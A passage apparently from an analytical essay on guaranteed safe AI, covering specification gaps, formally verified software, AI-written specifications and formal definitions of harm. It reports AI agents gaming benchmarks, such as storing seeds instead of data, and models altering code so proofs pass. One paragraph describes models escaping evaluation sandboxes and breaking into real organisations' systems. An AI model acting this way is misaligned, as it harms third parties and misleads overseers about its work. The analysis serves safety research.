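Advocates could answer that the task should have a limit too. As the first section described, they often frame verification as reaching a goal while avoiding forbidden conditions, and a system either achieves a goal such as "meet demand" or doesn't. The system could then accept the first plan that meets both requirements, without searching for the best one.

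How well this works depends on how demanding the goal is. Suppose 10,000 plans satisfy the safety specification, and 100 of them violate intent. If every plan reaches the goal, the first plan accepted is bad 1% of the time. If the operators raise the target so that all 100 bad plans reach it but only 900 acceptable ones do, 10% of the successful plans are bad. If they raise it until only 10 acceptable plans succeed, 91% of the successful plans are bad. A hard target can have much the same effect as maximisation, and commercial competition gives operators a reason to set hard targets.

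Another option is to limit the search directly. Skalse and colleagues mention *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. If the system chooses at random from the top 10% of passing plans, and all of the bad 1% are in that group, it violates intent 10% of the time. This is much better than 63%, but the operators give up some performance. The calculation also assumes that the options were not generated by a search for high scores. If developers trained the AI to propose high-scoring plans, far more than 1% of its proposals may be bad before any selection.

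A constraint can remove the problem completely if it covers everything that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people if the robot must keep every attribute outside the proxy at its starting level and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. On the recommendation platform, the system could then raise revenue only in ways that left diversity and well-being unchanged. But they call it "a difficult problem" to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The rule's coverage therefore matters more than its form, and people find it hard to write a rule that covers enough.

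### Capable models and written checks

Recent AI systems have repeatedly passed checks as written, but in ways that people rejected. The cases below all involved tests or benchmarks, not formal proofs.

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a data store gained speed by not storing its data. The paper's tool, Jitskit, uses AI agents to write a data store from scratch for a particular use. It tests each version for correctness and speed, then uses the results to design the next. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed suddenly increased about sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, inspected the code. The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The program stored only the 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a user asked for it. The values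 were correct, so the program passed every test.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute this to both a specification gap and a model gap, and say that a machine-checked proof would close neither. That is true if the proof's world model contains only the benchmark's values. But the written requirements included the rule that a read must return the last value written, and this program could not have been proved to follow that rule if the world model had allowed arbitrary values. There are far more possible 100-byte values than 16-byte seeds, so no program can recover them all from seeds. The case is good evidence that search exploits gaps, and it also supports using proofs over tests when the world model is broad enough.

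A second shortcut in the same experiments had a similar cause. The keys in one set of test data were consecutive whole numbers, and the program used each key directly as a position in memory. This was fast, but with ordinary keys such as text, two items could land in the same place and the program would silently return wrong answers. Trying to prove the program correct for all keys would have exposed this error too.

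Krentsel and colleagues list another case in which a proof would have helped less. Some large AI models consist of many sub-networks, called "experts", with a separate program that distributes work among them. An optimiser improved the program's score for distributing work evenly by sending none to some of the experts, because the objective did not require every expert to receive work. A proof would have confirmed the improvement, since the program did score better on the objective as written.

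Test environments failed to isolate AI models in two cases from 2026. During a cybersecurity benchmark, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown flaw to escape its test environment and reach the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's answers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered the real systems of three organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise. In both cases the evaluators had assumed the environment was isolated, and a proof that relied on the same assumption would not have prevented the breaches.

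These cases show that capable systems can find gaps their designers missed, but not how often they do. Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary coding agent without their safeguards either exploited the tests or produced slower programs than Jitskit. Pressure to improve a measured score may explain part of this contrast, though the tasks were also very different.

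Liu and colleagues responded by adding an AI auditor, which periodically looks for such shortcuts and writes new tests to block them. The resulting data stores passed all the tests, including the new ones, and were faster than the best existing alternative in all 18 configurations. So designers can narrow a gap in a specification while a system is searching it. But the auditor protects only against the shortcuts it recognises, and it was a person who noticed the sixfold gain.

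There is less evidence about proofs. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* describes how an AI agent that writes its own specification can make a proof succeed by restricting the inputs to an easy case. That agent weakens the specification, whereas the agent in the best-of-100 example searches within one that people have set. We cannot use test cases to tell how often the second kind of failure would occur with proofs, because a proof would have blocked some of the shortcuts that the tests allowed.

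## What formally verified software shows about wrong specifications

Engineers have been proving real software correct for long enough that other researchers have searched for the faults that remain. Critics would expect those faults to lie in the specifications and assumptions around the proof, while advocates would expect the proved code to be much more reliable than ordinary code.

### Three verified distributed systems

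A distributed system runs one service on several machines, so the service survives if one fails. The machines have to agree on the order of requests even when messages get lost or arrive twice, and programmers often make mistakes in the protocols for this. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single reliable one. Chapar is a data store in which anyone who can see a reply should also be able to see the message it answers.

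Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the protocols, despite searching for more than eight months.

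Most of the shim-layer bugs are model gaps, in which the real network or disk behaved worse than the developers had assumed. Verdi's server, for example, read from the network once and treated the result as a complete request, so it crashed when a request arrived in two pieces. In another case, a client could send extra commands by putting a line break inside a single command.

One of the eleven arose very close to the proved code. Verdi's developers automatically translate their proved program into another language. The proof did not cover memory use, and one of the translated functions used more memory the further a server fell behind. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed.

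The more important specification bug was in IronFleet, whose specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. If the request were a bank transfer, a duplicated message could move the money twice. The program filtered out duplicates, so nobody was harmed. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this property, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. The two sides therefore disagreed about what the program was meant to do, as well as about its specification. *DafnyCert* (2026), a paper on measuring how strong specifications are, notes that people have since reported specification bugs in other verified systems.

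The tool bugs were potentially worse. IronFleet's build tool looked for a line giving the verifier's error count. If the underlying prover crashed, that line could still show zero errors, and the build tool would then pass any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Comparing the parts of the verified systems with each other is fairer, since the same people searched every part. They found 16 bugs outside the proved protocols and none in them. This is strong evidence that proof prevents protocol bugs, although it comes from only three prototypes.

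They attribute the result to redundancy. A proved component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or verifier hides it. Suppose programmers get some requirement wrong in 10% of programs, and specification writers leave it out 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, only 0.5% of programs have an error that the proof misses. IronFleet's specification left out a requirement that its code still met. This protection depends on the mistakes being independent, which is harder to count on when one AI model writes both the program and the specification.

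### A verified compiler and a verified kernel

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so a compiler whose version gives a different result from the others is almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

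One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve what a program does. The proof did not cover CompCert's front end, the part that first reads the program, and Csmith found six mistranslations there. Two more bugs came from the developers' model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Csmith also found a handful of crashes.

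The proved middle part of CompCert, which rewrites programs to make them faster, did much better. This stage is error-prone in compilers, and it accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in GCC, a widely used compiler. They found no such bugs in CompCert, and then tested its development version for about six years of processor time without finding a mistranslation. Csmith did not generate programs with features such as decimal arithmetic, text strings or recursion, so this result does not cover the whole language.

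CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to some of the code that contained them. People can therefore extend a proof to cover more of a system after they find faults in the unverified parts.

The seL4 kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do with the machine. In 2009, its developers published a proof that its C code meets a specification, and stated that they assumed the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Yang and colleagues cite it as a proof that a faulty compiler could undermine. A verified compiler can remove most of the need to trust the compiler, but it needs a correct model of the processor, and the model in CompCert, one such compiler, turned out to be incomplete.

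Listing the assumptions shows testers where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the specifications, tools and shim layers, but not the proved code, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. The parts containing the bugs typically totalled a few hundred lines per system, out of tens of thousands. Even if proof only moves the problem, it may move it to a much smaller part of the system.

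### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now produce verified software with much less human work. Lean (2026), a presentation on the programming language and proof checker of that name, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean. The AI then proved that compressing any data with the converted library and decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit.

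This specification is good for a single line, but a compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It covers only files made by the matching compressor, even though an attacker can give the decompressor any file.

In April 2026, the kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that 105 million runs exposed two bugs. The post concluded that neither was in the proved code. One bug, attributed in the post to a missing specification, let an attacker make the program unusable. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

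The proof checker can also be wrong, although none of the serious tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was in the core that checks the reasoning. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account that they released a fix an hour after receiving the report. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a bogus proof of that theorem as checked.

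An AI that searches hard for accepted proofs may find bugs in a proof checker more often than mathematicians do. Running several independently written checkers on the same proof helps, because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in each one. The Lean project lists at least three alternatives to its standard checker.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Experts wrote most of the specifications above. Several studies from 2026 measured how often specifications written by AI models are empty, altered or too weak, even though a verifier accepts them.

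In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 verified specifications for short Java programs, all but 749 of them written by AI models. They found that 22.7% had no *postcondition*, the part of a specification that restricts a program's output. In more than half of these cases, the model had returned the program with no specification at all, and the verifier accepted it because there was nothing to check.

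In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier experiment and found a far higher rate of missing postconditions. The verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The instructions probably explain much of this, since the example in them had no postcondition either. Misu and colleagues also found that the rate depended on the instructions. With one family of prompts, 2.6% of verified specifications had no postcondition, and with two others, about a third had none.

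A model can also make a proof succeed by changing the program. In 5.6% of the specifications that Misu and colleagues studied, the model had altered the code it was supposed to describe. *DafnyPro* (2026), a paper on AI-written proofs, describes a checker that reliably catches this by removing everything the model added for the proof and rejecting the result unless the remaining program is identical to the original. A machine can detect a missing postcondition just as easily, and neither check requires knowing what people want.

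Weak specifications are harder to catch. One program in the study by Misu and colleagues swaps uppercase and lowercase letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The AI-written postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into "Q" would pass. The postcondition did not restrict the other characters.

To measure how weak the specifications were, Misu and colleagues tested each one against correct outputs and deliberately wrong ones. Only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. This figure is approximate, because the automatic score agreed with human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications. Most of the models were old by 2026 standards, but a later test used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on a 2026 model. On the harder of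 two benchmarks, Codex produced verified specifications for 74% of the tasks, but only 25% of the tasks got one that also met the same standard. That share rose to 41% when Codex could see its scores on a separate set of tests.

Human review can miss flaws in a specification. *Intent Formalization* describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

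All these measures compare a specification with a program or with known answers. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the specification gap. The researchers took 903 C programs that people had written for programming contests and that gave wrong answers. They gave three AI models each program and the original problem, without saying that the program was wrong, and asked for a specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail. The table counts specifications that were well formed but let the faulty program pass.

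| Model | Well-formed specifications | Faulty program passed | Specification copied the error | Specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (16.9%) | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (4.5%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13.5%) | 36 | 33 |

Overall, 185 of 1,730 well-formed specifications (10.7%) accepted a wrong program. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other failures were less dangerous, because a malformed or mistaken specification usually blocks the proof, and someone then has to investigate.

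In 111 of the 185 cases, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. This weakens the redundancy argument, because the specification is no longer independent of the program. In the earlier example, programmers made a mistake in 10% of programs, and the mistake remained after the proof in 0.5% of programs. If the specification always contains the same mistake as the program, that 0.5% rises to 10%. Writing the specification before anyone has seen the code should help, though Wang and colleagues found that asking the models to work out the requirements first made almost no difference by itself. They had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

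Finished programs can have fewer faults than their weak specifications suggest. Vempaty and colleagues ran hidden tests on 1,545 fully verified programs from their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, and 229 (14.8%) failed. On a different benchmark, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could also explain some failures. Of the 1,316 programs in the first group that passed the tests, only 535 also passed further checks, including whether the specification accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. So many programs were right even though their specifications fell short, as with IronFleet.

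### How far the record carries over to AI safety

A compiler has an unusually clear specification. The machine code must do what the source program does, and both are written in formal languages. Csmith could find errors without a human judge because every correct compiler had to produce the same answer. Even so, the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with no defined meaning and 52 where the compiler may choose among several meanings. Yang and colleagues warn that descriptions of programming languages are complex and easy to get wrong.

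A kernel's specification is clear for a different reason. Its designers are entitled to decide what happens when a program asks for more memory, and people who write programs for the kernel adapt. People who write a rule against harm have no such freedom, because whether an action harms someone depends on that person's life and interests. "Do no harm" also has no second, trusted implementation to compare with the first.

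The success of proved code should carry over to AI fairly well, because a sound proof rules out violations of its specification whatever the subject. Only 2 of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications, but experts wrote those specifications for tasks that computer scientists had studied for decades. The share is likely to be larger when the intent is harder to write down. The model gap is likely to grow too, because a human body or an economy is much harder to describe than a network that loses messages.

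The older record also comes from programmers trying to build a good system. IronFleet's developers filtered out duplicate requests although their specification did not require it. An AI agent rewarded only for speed would have a reason to remove the filter, and the seven-line change shows that the proof would not have prevented the removal.

For these reasons, the record of formal verification is most useful for the narrow applications that advocates of guaranteed safe AI now favour, such as secure software. A limit on the load that a grid controller may put on a power line is a similar case, since engineers can measure the load and agree on the limit. A rule that the controller must not harm the people it serves is much less like anything in the record. Cutting power to one district may prevent a wider blackout, so whoever writes the rule would first have to say what the cut should be compared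 with.

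## Defining harm for a single decision

A rule against harm looks easier to write than a full account of what people value, and advocates of guaranteed safe AI often propose to write only the rule. The thesis that Dalrymple wrote for ARIA in 2024 set out to challenge the view that nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety. One of its examples of a specification is a formula about harm. In simplified notation:

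Pr(for some person v: Harmed(v) if the AI acts, and not Harmed(v) if it does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

### Reading the formula

The probability covers everything the world model leaves uncertain, such as the weather, equipment faults and other people's choices. For each way these could turn out, the model produces two courses of events, one in which the AI acts and one in which it does nothing. The weather and the faults are the same in both. "Harmed(v)" is a statement about person v that is true or false in each course of events. The thesis does not define it, but says that people can write the definition in the same language as the rest of the model.

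A scenario counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed when the AI acts but would not have been harmed if it had done nothing. The total probability of such scenarios must stay below one in 10,000. ARIA's May 2026 thesis keeps the comparison with doing nothing. One of its example specifications is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

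Suppose that 10,000 homes will lose power in a storm if a grid controller does nothing, and that the controller can prevent this by cutting off 500 homes. If all 500 are among the 10,000, the cut does not count as harm under this definition, because those homes would have lost power anyway. If even one of them would have kept its power, the cut counts as harm.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If the controller has replaced human operators, doing nothing could mean leaving the grid unattended or handing it back to them. An unattended grid might soon fail, and then almost anything the controller did would pass. The comparison with human operators is much more demanding.

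The formula also doesn't count benefits. An AI that dispatches ambulances might have a plan that would save a hundred people but injure one other person who would otherwise have been fine. Injuring one person is enough to violate the specification, so the plan is forbidden if the probability of that injury is above one in 10,000. The specification would allow the AI to let the hundred die, because they would also have died if it had done nothing.

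The number of victims does not matter either, so a system with a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring one person fails while one with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a million people passes.

Advocates could reply that a safety rule should be this cautious about injuring bystanders, and that a separate specification can reward saving lives. They could also set a stricter limit for worse harms. But then someone has to decide how bad each harm is, and people who assess AI systems set very different thresholds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and finds no definition of "severe harm" in it. The review sets its own threshold at more than $1 billion of economic damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable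 Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an illustrative safety case for a coding agent that sets the threshold for "unacceptable harm" at $10 million or a single death.

### Why experiments may not settle whether a system complies

Even after people have agreed on all these definitions, they may be unable to find out whether a system meets the specification. Take a decision that affects one person at a time. Let p be the probability that the person comes to harm with the AI, and q the probability without it. The formula limits a third quantity, h, which is the probability that the person comes to harm with the AI and would not have done so without it. Knowing p and q only places h within a range:

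max(0, p − q) ≤ h ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

The upper limit holds because everyone counted in h comes to harm with the AI and would avoid it without the AI. The lower limit holds because at most a share q of people would have come to harm anyway, so at least a share p − q must come to harm only with the AI.

If p and q are both 1%, h can be anywhere from 0 to 1%. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group, about 100 people in each would come to harm. The AI might change nothing for anyone, making h zero. Or it might rescue everyone who would have come to harm and injure a different 1%, making h 1%, a hundred times the permitted level. The trial results would look the same in both cases.

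A larger trial would measure p and q more precisely, but it would not reveal h, because nobody can both receive the treatment and go without it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a randomised trial shows how outcomes are distributed in each group, but not what outcome each person would have had in the other group.

Knowing more about each person can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people a change makes worse off, given what is known about each person beforehand. Suppose a blood test divides patients into two equal groups. In one group, 2% come to harm without the AI and nobody does with it. In the other, 2% come to harm with the AI and nobody does without it. The overall rates are still 1% each, but h must now be exactly 1%, all of it in the second group.

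In this example the doctors no longer need to know h, because they can use the AI for the first group only. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves a related result about trials in which researchers also know which treatment each patient would have chosen. Under the paper's conditions, if the data determine the exact rate of harm and that rate is above zero, the data also show that, among patients who would have made the same choice, the treatment either harms nobody or benefits nobody.

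A detailed world model gives a single value for h, because it describes what would happen to the same person under both actions. But two models can fit the results of every possible experiment and still give different values for h. A proof that h is below one in 10,000 may therefore depend on an assumption that no experiment could refute. This part of the model gap is a serious problem in medicine, where people respond to treatment for reasons that nobody can fully observe. It is a smaller problem for a power grid, because engineers understand the equipment well enough to work out which lines would have failed.

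A cautious verifier could use the upper limit. If q is not close to 100%, p itself must then be below one in 10,000, so the comparison with doing nothing no longer helps the system pass. A surgical AI that lost 1% of its patients would fail even if every patient it lost would have died without surgery.

### Comparing averages instead

Another option is to stop comparing two outcomes for the same person. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) recommend calling a treatment harmful if it lowers the average benefit to patients, which a trial can measure. In the simple case above, the specification would limit p − q instead of h. But an AI that rescued 1% of people and injured a different 1% would count as harmless under this definition.

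Their main argument is that comparing outcomes person by person can rank treatments in a circle. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have the latent infection (rank 4) |
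| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop an extensively drug-resistant infection (rank 2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant infection (rank 3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment seemed to help at least as many patients as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if it had not treated them. Comparing averages avoids this cycle because all three options have the same average rank, 3.5.

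The circle depends on comparing each option with the one before it. If the hospital instead compares both drugs with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients and weak ones harm at least two-thirds, so the strong ones are clearly less harmful. ARIA's comparison with doing nothing also avoids the circle, if the meaning of "nothing" stays fixed. A regulator who approved each version of an AI system by comparing it with the previous version could still end up in a circle.

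### Preemption and failing to benefit

ARIA's formula resembles the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the *counterfactual comparative account*. It holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley found two problems with this account so serious that he proposed abandoning the concept of harm, which he called "a Frankensteinian jumble". In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern try to solve both problems.

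The first is *preemption*, in which one cause of a bad outcome acts before another that would have had the same result. In one of their examples, a military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that it cannot clearly identify. It does, and the camp turns out to hold refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so according to the counterfactual comparative account the drone did not harm them.

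ARIA's formula has the same gap if "Harmed" means only that a person dies. An AI that searches hard for profitable plans could exploit it, for example by emptying bank accounts that a thief was about to empty. The modellers could try to fix this by defining "Harmed" as "killed or robbed by the AI", but the specification would then have to define what it means for the AI to cause a death or a loss.

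The other problem is distinguishing harming someone from failing to benefit them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which few people would accept.

A comparison with doing nothing avoids this result, because keeping the clubs counts as doing nothing. But under this comparison, no omission counts as harm. If an AI that monitors a hospital ward fails to call a nurse when a patient stops breathing, the outcome is the same as if it had done nothing, so the formula records no harm. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing groups of AI agents after something goes wrong, treats an omission as a possible cause of harm based on the agent's duties. This works well for the hospital ward if someone has written down the AI's duties.

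### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues address preemption with a more careful definition of causation, and failure to benefit with a *default utility*. They give every outcome o a number u(o) between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the person. The default utility d is the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An action that led to outcome o harmed the person if two conditions hold:

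- H1: the outcome is worse than the default, so u(o) < d.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so u(o) < u(o′).

The action *strictly* harmed the person if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- H3: the alternative would not really have led to anything worse, so u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would in fact have followed.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because H2's test of causation allows some facts to stay fixed. In an example from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If that fact stays fixed and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

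In the golf example, the default is having no clubs. Robin ends up exactly at the default, so H1 fails and there is no harm. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his long-serving caddie, before every season, the default could reasonably be that Robin gets them. Batman would then harm Robin by keeping the clubs.

Tipping works the same way. A customer does not tip a waiter, who would have been better off with the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, the default is a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer does the waiter no harm. Beckers and colleagues point out that the golf and tipping examples can have exactly the same causal structure and utilities, so only the default distinguishes harm from no harm.

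Their example of an autonomous car shows that the list of alternatives also matters. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. The manufacturer allows a driver 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured (utility 0.5). If the car had hit the vehicle, his injuries might have been worse (utility 0). The default is that he escapes injury (utility 1).

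H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 also holds, because the car did not in fact hit the stationary vehicle, and if we keep that fixed, Bob would have been unhurt without the turn into the fence. So the car harmed him. But H3 fails, because without the turn the car would actually have hit the vehicle, with a worse result. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the car caused harm but not strict harm, and that it was justified.

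Bob replies that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes this third option and he is right about his driving, H3 holds for that alternative and the car strictly harmed him. If the default were 0.5, perhaps because passengers accept a minor injury to avoid a worse one, H1 would fail and there would be no harm. The same crash can count as strict harm, harm that is not strict, or no harm, depending on which alternatives the model includes and what default it uses.

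### A default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm as how much better off the person would have been if the system had taken a *default action*. If the person would have been no better off, the harm is zero. Averaging the harm over all possible outcomes gives the expected harm of a decision before the system makes it.

The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but treatment 1 leaves no one worse off than no treatment would, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of natural recovery, these patients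 make up 10% of the total (0.5 × 0.2). Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

To give an AI system the same preference, they subtract a penalty for expected harm from the utility it maximises. They also prove that no objective based only on actions and outcomes can replace this penalty in general. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in the environment will lead the system to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains in the new environment.

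The paper's proof relies on pairs of environments with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. Such pairs are also a problem for the paper's own method, because a system that learned only from outcomes could not tell which of the two environments it was in. The paper acknowledges that the method needs a causal model, or a good approximation to one, and suggests using the upper limit on harm where there is no such model. But the two treatments have the same survival rate, so trials of each against no treatment give the same range of possible harm for both, from 0 to 20%. A system that used the upper limit would rate them as equally harmful, although the definition was motivated by the difference in harm between them.

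The method changed the recommended dose in a calculation about aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Richens and colleagues used a model of how symptoms respond to dose, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials, and took a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a heavy penalty on harm, the best dose was 17.3 mg. A dose below 19.3 mg could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. In this calculation, "harm" meant worse symptoms than without the drug, so side effects did not count. The result also depends on how the model links each patient's outcomes at different doses, which the trials could not test.

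*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends this approach to systems that make a series of decisions and learn from the results. Its method penalises a system for the proportion of people who do worse than they would have done under a reference action. In a small example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication twice. Choosing surgery both times gives a total benefit of 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Choosing surgery only the first time gives a total of 29 and halves the rate of harm. The paper reports a similar trade-off in simulations and also applies the method to data on HIV treatment.

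To calculate the harm rate, Li and colleagues have to assume how strongly a patient's outcome under one action correlates with the same patient's outcome under the other, which they acknowledge the data cannot reveal. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed, as in one version of their method, with surgery better than medication by 1 point on average and a standard deviation of 2 points under each. Surgery then harms 36% of patients if the correlation is zero and 13% if it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusion changes. A verifier could do the same, but it would have to use the worst correlation that anyone considered plausible.

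Watching a trained system does not reveal exactly how much harm it expects to cause either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a system acts on an internal model of the world. They prove that its behaviour puts bounds on how much harm it believes its decisions cause, but generally does not determine the exact amount. This supports using an explicit world model, as guaranteed safe AI does, because people can at least read its assumptions.

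### What each side objects to

Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default action itself does no harm by definition. For example, a doctor may follow clinical guidelines and prescribe the standard drug, and the patient may have a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm, though the patient was clearly harmed. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally correct action. One should compare the drug with no treatment to find the harm it did, and compare withholding treatment with following the guidelines to find whether a doctor who withheld it was negligent.

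Beckers and colleagues also object to how Richens and colleagues handle preemption. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have robbed him, Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of Alice's theft and ignore that it stopped Eve. Critics say this leaves the modeller free to choose which effects to count. Richens and colleagues answer that people are asking different questions in different cases. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob, killing him painlessly, because Eve is about to torture him to death. The two examples have the same causal structure, but many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Someone therefore has to decide whether to count the direct effect or the total effect.

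In turn, they argue that the definition with a default utility implies harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning within range of two enemy marksmen. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The first marksman did not fire, and the test in H2 allows us to hold that fact fixed while supposing that the officer attempts a rescue, in which case the soldier survives. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him, although he would have died whatever the officer did. H3 doesn't prevent this result, because the real alternative, attempting a rescue, was equally bad.

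A single default utility also causes problems when several people act. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, who had $1, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1 again, so if the default is $1, the theft counts as harmless. For the theft to count as harm, the default would have to exceed the money Bob began with and rise with the amount Alice stole.

For a verifier, the practical difference may matter more than these puzzles. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, deciding whether harm occurred can require checking a huge number of combinations of actions and facts, though they expect real cases to involve few variables. Richens and colleagues point out that the definition cannot handle even their own model of drug doses, in which the dose can take any value in a range. But ARIA's formula needs more than a default action. "Doing nothing" is a default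 action, but "Harmed" also needs a level below which a person counts as harmed, which is close to a default utility, so whoever uses the formula has to choose both.

### Who chooses the default

Neither definition includes a method for choosing its default. Beckers and colleagues say that they have no general method, that reasonable people can disagree about the choice, and that this flexibility is an advantage. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever is asking about harm.

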